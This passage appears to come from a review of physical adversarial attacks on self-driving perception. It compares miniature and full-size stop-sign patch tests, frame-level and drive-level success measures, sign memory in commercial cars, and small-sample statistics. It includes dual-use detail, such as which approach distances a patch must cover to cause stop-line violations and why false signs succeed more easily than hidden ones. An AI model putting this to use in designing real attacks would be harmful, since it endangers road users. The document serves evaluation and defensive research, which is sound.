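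| Sato and colleagues, Camry | 1:1 | Daytime | No patch | 45 km/h | OpenPilot, with its lane output replaced |

The car-park roof was more than 20 times as bright as the brightest paper road, so the full-size test is better evidence about sunshine. The miniature test is better evidence about how an attack responds to changes in light, because Sato and colleagues tried 12 lighting conditions, while Wang and colleagues kept the light almost constant to compare runs.

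None of the full-size tests in the table includes results for rain, fog or darkness. Zhou and colleagues covered a wider range of conditions by photographing 1:12 model cars at night and in artificial fog, although thin laboratory fog does not scale correctly.

The difference in distance comes more from the design of the experiments than from the size of laboratories. A sign test has to cover a long approach because the sign's image grows so much as the car gets closer. With the example camera from the earlier scaling calculations, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide spans about 20 pixels at 50 metres and 200 at 5 metres. A patch that works only in the larger image may not hide the sign until the car is about 5 metres away.

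Low speed probably made the hiding attacks harder. At 8 km/h, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, so a camera that records 20 frames per second captures about 450 frames. At 35 mph (56 km/h), the camera captures only 64. Most of the cars that Wang and colleagues tested remembered a sign after detecting it, so each extra frame was another chance for the attack to fail. The 6.67% may therefore underestimate the success rate at normal road speeds, although motion blur could make the attacks less successful. The faster test on the Negev track cannot resolve this because it used different signs, a different car and a different definition of success.

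### The effect of unknown software

The gap between the strong results on paper roads and the 6.67% on commercial cars does not establish that scaled tests exaggerate the danger, because the studies differed in both the size of the scene and the attacker's knowledge, and the effects of the two cannot be separated. Sato and colleagues computed their patch for the network they tested and matched its greys to the camera, whereas Wang and colleagues had neither advantage.

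A second experiment by Wang and colleagues partly separates the two. They printed the attacks at full size, recorded the altered stop signs outdoors from 0 to 30 metres, and tested research models on the recordings. The table shows frame-level success for those models and, in the last column, the combinations that hid a stop sign on the car-park roof.

| Attack | Model used to compute the patch | Average of six other research models | Commercial cars |
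|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 42.6% | 1 of 4 combinations |
| SIB | 87.1% | 38.9% | 1 of 4 combinations |
| FTE | 47.5% | 35.7% | 0 of 4 combinations |

Every sign in this table was full size, so scale cannot explain the differences. Changing from a known model to unknown research models lowered the average success rate from about 64% to 39%. On the commercial cars, two of the 12 stop-sign combinations worked (17%), and none of the 18 speed-limit combinations did. The drop from research models to commercial cars is hard to interpret because success on the cars was measured per drive instead of per frame, which is much stricter for an attack that has to hide a sign throughout an approach. The patches also differed, because the team computed the ones for the cars on different models from those used for some of the patches in the first column.

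The Tencent demonstration fits the same pattern. Its target was a closed commercial system, but the laboratory had reverse-engineered it and could test ideas on the car's own network before placing any stickers. The attack worked on a full-size car. These results suggest that lack of access to the software explains a good part of the drop in attack success between laboratory and road, although they do not rule out an effect of scale.

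No published study appears to have measured the effect of scale directly by using the same printed patch, camera and software at both sizes. Zhu and colleagues came close when they printed whole pictures of patched objects and photographed them, which is a kind of scaled test, and also attached printed patches to real objects. Without success rates for either, the two tests cannot be compared.

The commercial car that missed the stop sign with two of the six patches would be a good subject for such a test. Morgulis and colleagues could not use their car for the television tests because it recognised signs only while moving, but the cars that Wang and colleagues used could detect a sign while parked. Researchers could print the same six altered signs at 1:5, each 15 centimetres wide, and place them in front of the parked car at a fifth of the original distances. At 2 metres, the example lens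 would blur the sign by little more than one pixel. If the same two patches hid the small sign and the other four did not, the miniature would have predicted the result on a real car.

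## Counting success, from single frames to whole drives

To compare a small sign with a full-size one, researchers have to count success the same way in both tests. Suppose a car takes 50 pictures of a patched stop sign as it approaches, and its detector misses the sign in 45 of them. Frame-level success, the share of images in which the attack misleads the model, is 90%. But the other five detections may be enough to make the car brake. If the car stops on every approach, drive-level success, the share of approaches in which the vehicle's behavior or display ends up wrong, is 0% for the same patch.

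### Confidence, detections and steering angles

Many small-scale tests report the detector's average confidence, which is only indirectly related to what a car does. D'Urso and colleagues recorded an average of about 0.42 with their strongest patches. That average could come from frames that all score 0.42, or from frames that alternate between 0.80 and 0.04. With a threshold of 0.25, the detector would report the sign in every frame in the first case, but in only half of them in the second.

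A detection rate removes this ambiguity, but it does not show whether the misses were scattered or consecutive. The QCar 2 trials in *RACF*, which used a digital patch, show how this can affect braking. When the patch covered 30 or 60% of the sign, confidence fell, but the detector still found the sign occasionally and the car braked in time. When it covered 90% or more, the car braked too late or not at all. A patch that lasted half a second removed 7 or 8 detections and made half of the stops fail, while one that lasted three seconds removed 48 to 58 and made all of them fail.

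In the main trials, the car stopped properly 30 times out of 30 without the patch and 5 times out of 30 with it. A blank rectangle over nearly the whole sign might have had the same effect, but *RACF* reports no such baseline. The number of stops is also unclear, because ten runs with two stops each would make 20, not 30.

Steering predictions have a similar weakness. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three complete driving programs in the CARLA simulator. Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three. Patches designed to steer it changed the direction the neural network predicted, but the car stayed in its lane because a controller or a GPS-based rule overrode the network. For one program, the attack made the car leave its lane only after the researchers switched off the GPS-based rule.

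A closed-loop test records where the car goes, but cars also drift a little without an attack. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of driving models that produce written reasoning as well as a path, therefore subtracts the normal drift from the deviation under attack. An attack succeeds only if the remainder, averaged over several consecutive time steps, exceeds a threshold, so a momentary deviation does not count.

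Research on ordinary driving suggests that simpler measures may be useful. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared scores from recorded scenes with scores from simulated drives. Earlier work had found no reliable link between a planned path's distance from the reference path and driving quality. A newer score that includes collisions and progress ranked eight driving methods in nearly the same order as the simulated drives did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. With only eight methods, the true correlation could be from about 0.5 to 0.98, and none of the methods was tested under attack.

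### Stop signs in a full driving system

Wang, Luo and colleagues measured the gap between missed stop-sign detections and actual violations in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). They printed five altered signs at full size, using the RP₂, SIB and FTE attacks that part of the same team later tried on commercial cars. They filmed each sign at the roadside from 45 down to 4 metres away, divided this distance into nine ranges, and ran the detectors on at least 400 frames per range.

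The driving took place in a simulator. As the car approached a stop sign, software deleted its detections of the sign at the rate at which the detector had missed the printed sign at that distance. If the detector had missed the printed sign in 60% of frames at a certain distance, the car lost 60% of its detections there. The rest of the system consisted of a tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

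The signs went undetected in an average of 71.2, 53.3, 53.1, 41.0 and 5.2% of frames, but none caused a violation. The researchers made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h) and counted only the speeds at which the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign.

| Distance | YOLOv2, plain sign | YOLOv2, RP₂ patch | YOLOv5, plain sign | YOLOv5, FTE patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 100% | 91.2% |
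| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| 30–35 m | 0% | 0% | 52.3% | 3.9% |
| 35–40 m | 0% | 0% | 25.3% | 0% |
| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average share missed | 66.4% | 71.2% | 26.0% | 41.0% |

The 71.2% is only 4.8 percentage points above the 66.4% that the same formula gives for the plain sign. Most of both averages comes from distances beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 could not detect either sign. The patch had a clear effect only within 10 metres. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the patched sign slightly more often than the plain one.

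Wang, Luo and colleagues argue that only certain distances matter for braking. A detection closer than the car's braking distance comes too late to prevent a violation, and hiding a sign has no effect at distances where the detector could not have seen it anyway. At the study's hard braking rate of 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. The RP₂ patch therefore worked best where the car could no longer stop, and the FTE patch worked best so far away that the car still had plenty of time to detect the sign.

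The researchers then computed new patches with these distances in mind. With one version of the RP₂ patch, violations at 25 mph rose from none to nine in ten runs. The share of missed frames rose from 33.1 to 54.7% within the critical distances but only from 71.2 to 74.2% on average over all distances, so the overall average barely showed the increase that mattered for violations.

The finding of no violations with the older patches also depends on how hard the car brakes. When the researchers reduced the braking to 3.4 metres per second squared, violations occurred at 35 mph in 20% of runs with the original FTE patch under one tracker setting and 50% under another. The car then needs about 36 metres to stop, and at that distance YOLOv5 detected even the plain sign in only a quarter of frames. The study gives no control for this case, so some of these violations might have happened without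 a patch.

Speed can make a similar difference. In another test, the team digitally applied a published T-shirt patch that hides pedestrians from detectors. With YOLOv3, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in none of ten runs at 25 mph, five of ten at 30 mph and eight of ten at 35 mph.

Another source of uncertainty is that the simulator deleted detections at random, independently in each frame, whereas real misses tend to cluster. One of the trackers tested drops a sign only after 40 misses in a row. If a patch causes independent misses in 90% of frames, the chance of 40 in a row starting at any given frame is 1.5%, and clustering would raise it. But the same tracker needs four consecutive detections to register a sign, and clustering makes those more likely too. The simulated violation rate could therefore be too high or too low.

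### Cars that remember signs

A tracker usually keeps an object in memory for no more than about three seconds, but Wang, Xie and colleagues found that some commercial cars store traffic signs for much longer. They parked each car, displayed an ordinary sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove the car past where the sign had been. A car that had stored a speed limit displayed it after passing that spot, while a car that had stored a stop sign kept displaying it until it passed.

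Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory in all three runs at each setting. The fourth, which recognised only stop signs, never did. The memory lasted through the longest wait tested, 60 seconds, and may last longer, but it apparently ends when the car passes the sign's position. A one-second display, the shortest tested, was enough for the three cars to store the sign, and a shorter one may be too.

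Because of this memory, a single detection anywhere on the approach can defeat a patch meant to hide a sign, which makes hiding one harder. Creating a false sign is easier, because the car's system has to misclassify the pattern as a sign only once.

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason why 28 of their 30 attack combinations failed on these cars. The results for individual cars fit this explanation poorly. The only car that any patch fooled had a memory, and the car without one resisted all six stop-sign patches. The scoring may explain part of this mismatch, because an attack counted as a failure if the car displayed the stop sign even once, whether or not it had a memory.

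### Ten chances to detect a sign

Suppose an approach has ten independent segments, and the car can detect and memorise a sign in any of them. A patch that hides a real sign must succeed in all ten. If its probability of success is 0.9 in each segment, its probability over the whole drive is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A poster that passes for a sign needs to succeed only once. If its probability of success is 0.1 in each segment, its probability over the whole drive is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The poster is therefore almost twice as likely as the patch to succeed over a whole drive, although its success rate per segment is only one-ninth as high.

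The results depend heavily on the assumption that the segments are independent. If one condition, such as the light that afternoon, decided the outcome of the entire approach, the patch would succeed on 90% of drives and the poster on 10%. Without any assumption about how the segments are related, the patch's success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 90%, and the poster's from 10 to 100%.

Wang, Xie and colleagues use the same reasoning in two general formulas. They divide the detection distance *d* into *n* equal ranges and measure the frame-level success *f*ᵢ in each. The car drives at speed *v* and needs a time *t* to memorise a sign, so it has *d*/(*vt*) chances to do so. Drive-level success is then

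SysHA = ∏ *f*ᵢ^(*d*/(*nvt*)) for hiding a sign, and

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − *f*ᵢ)^(*d*/(*nvt*)) for making a false one appear,

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all *n* ranges. With ten ranges and ten chances, the exponent is 1 and the formulas give the 35% and 65% above. Multiplying the terms requires independence, although the study does not state this assumption.

The formulas are also very sensitive to *t*, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. For a sign detectable from 30 metres, a car at 25 mph and a patch that works in 90% of frames at every distance, SysHA is 75% if the car needs one second to memorise a sign, but 0.3% if it needs 0.05 seconds. Wang, Xie and colleagues averaged their results over memorisation times from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds, which hides this range.

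On this measure, RP₂'s success rate against the model used to compute the attack fell from 56.8% of frames to 6.6% of drives, and SIB's fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. In transfer attacks, the average for the three hiding attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. SIB also has a version that creates a false stop sign. Its frame-level success rate was about a third of the hiding version's, but its estimated drive-level success rate was higher, at 87.6%.

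SysHA and the violation rate can disagree because they measure different failures. SysHA is a better guide to what appears on a dashboard than to whether a car stops. For example, RP₂ hid the sign in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, which greatly reduces its SysHA. But a car at 25 mph that first detects a stop sign at that distance will display it correctly and still cross the stop line.

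False signs show the same difference. For *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues printed patterns on 60-centimetre posters and drove two commercial cars past them, ten times per scenario. They moved the car away after each run to clear its memory. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. In a separate test with research software, a false stop sign worked in only 47.8% of frames at night, and the researchers argue that memory could raise this to 100% per drive. The prediction is reasonable, but the commercial cars were tested on sunny afternoons, so those runs don't confirm it for night driving.

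Making a car brake for a false sign seems to be harder. In digital images, the detector used to design the SIB pattern mistook it for a stop sign 98.6% of the time. In Ma and colleagues' simulator, the pattern never stopped the car in ten runs, because the detector recognised it only at short range. Their own pattern worked from farther away and stopped the car every time. How long the pattern stayed in view also mattered in *Dynamic Deception*. A T-shirt pattern failed in all ten runs when one pedestrian wore it. When two pedestrians each wore half of it, it stopped the simulated car in up to half of the runs, but only if they walked along with the car and stayed in its view.

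### What small samples allow

Even a well-chosen measure gives an imprecise estimate when there are few trials. On their miniature road, Cao and colleagues hid the traffic cone at 18 of 20 positions, a success rate of 90%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of plausible values for the true rate, runs from about 70 to 97%. This interval covers only chance variation among those positions, so another printed cone or a different lamp could move the result outside it.

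When an attack fails in all three drives, the range of plausible success rates is even wider. An attack with a true success rate of *p* fails three times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)³. This falls to 2.5% when *p* reaches 71%, the upper end of the two-sided 95% exact interval. Wang, Xie and colleagues write that they could not calculate statistical significance for single combinations because three identical results have no variance, but the exact interval does not need any. Ten failures in ten runs still allow a true rate of up to 31%. Researchers would need 72 drives without a single success to bring the upper limit down to 5%.

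Near-identical frames add little information. At 20 frames per second, each of D'Urso and colleagues' static recordings would contain 300 frames. If the correlation between successive frames is ρ and decays exponentially with time, *N* frames carry about as much information as *N*(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.95, the 300 frames are equivalent to about eight independent frames, all showing the same placement of the sign. The same caution applies to the stop-sign study, which took its 400 frames per distance range from a single video of each range.

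Repeated drives can also be nearly redundant. The commercial-car test produced six successes in 90 attacked drives, which would give a Wilson interval of 3 to 14%. But all three drives in each combination had the same outcome, so it is safer to count two successes in 30 combinations, which widens the interval to 2 to 21%. Even that interval may be too narrow, because the combinations shared cars and attack methods.

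Extra attempts can inflate a success rate as well. For tests on recorded scenes, *ReasonBreak* counts an attack as successful if any one of several altered inputs works. Under this rule, ten independent attempts that each have a 10% chance of working would give a success rate of about 65%. That rate is a fair measure for an attacker who can try repeatedly, but not for someone who puts up one printed sign.

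### What a scaled test has to report

D'Urso and colleagues recommend that researchers publish viewing conditions and strong baselines along with any measured weakness. For a scaled test, readers need the following facts:

- the scale ratio in every direction, with the measured size of the road, sign, patch and vehicle;
- the camera's height, angle, lens, focus, resolution and frame rate, and its distance from the target in both laboratory and full-scale units;
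- the vehicle's speed, the rule used to convert it to full scale, its braking strength and the delay between camera and motors;
- the light level, the printer and paper, and which parts of the attack were printed, shown on a screen or added digitally;
- the software version, any tracking or memory of earlier detections, and how much the attacker knew about the system;
- the results of the benign control and of a plain patch of the same size, at each distance and light level;
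- the exact rule for success, including any confidence threshold, with separate results for each distance range;
- the number of successes and of independent trials, what the researchers reset between trials, and how many patches they tried and discarded beforehand.
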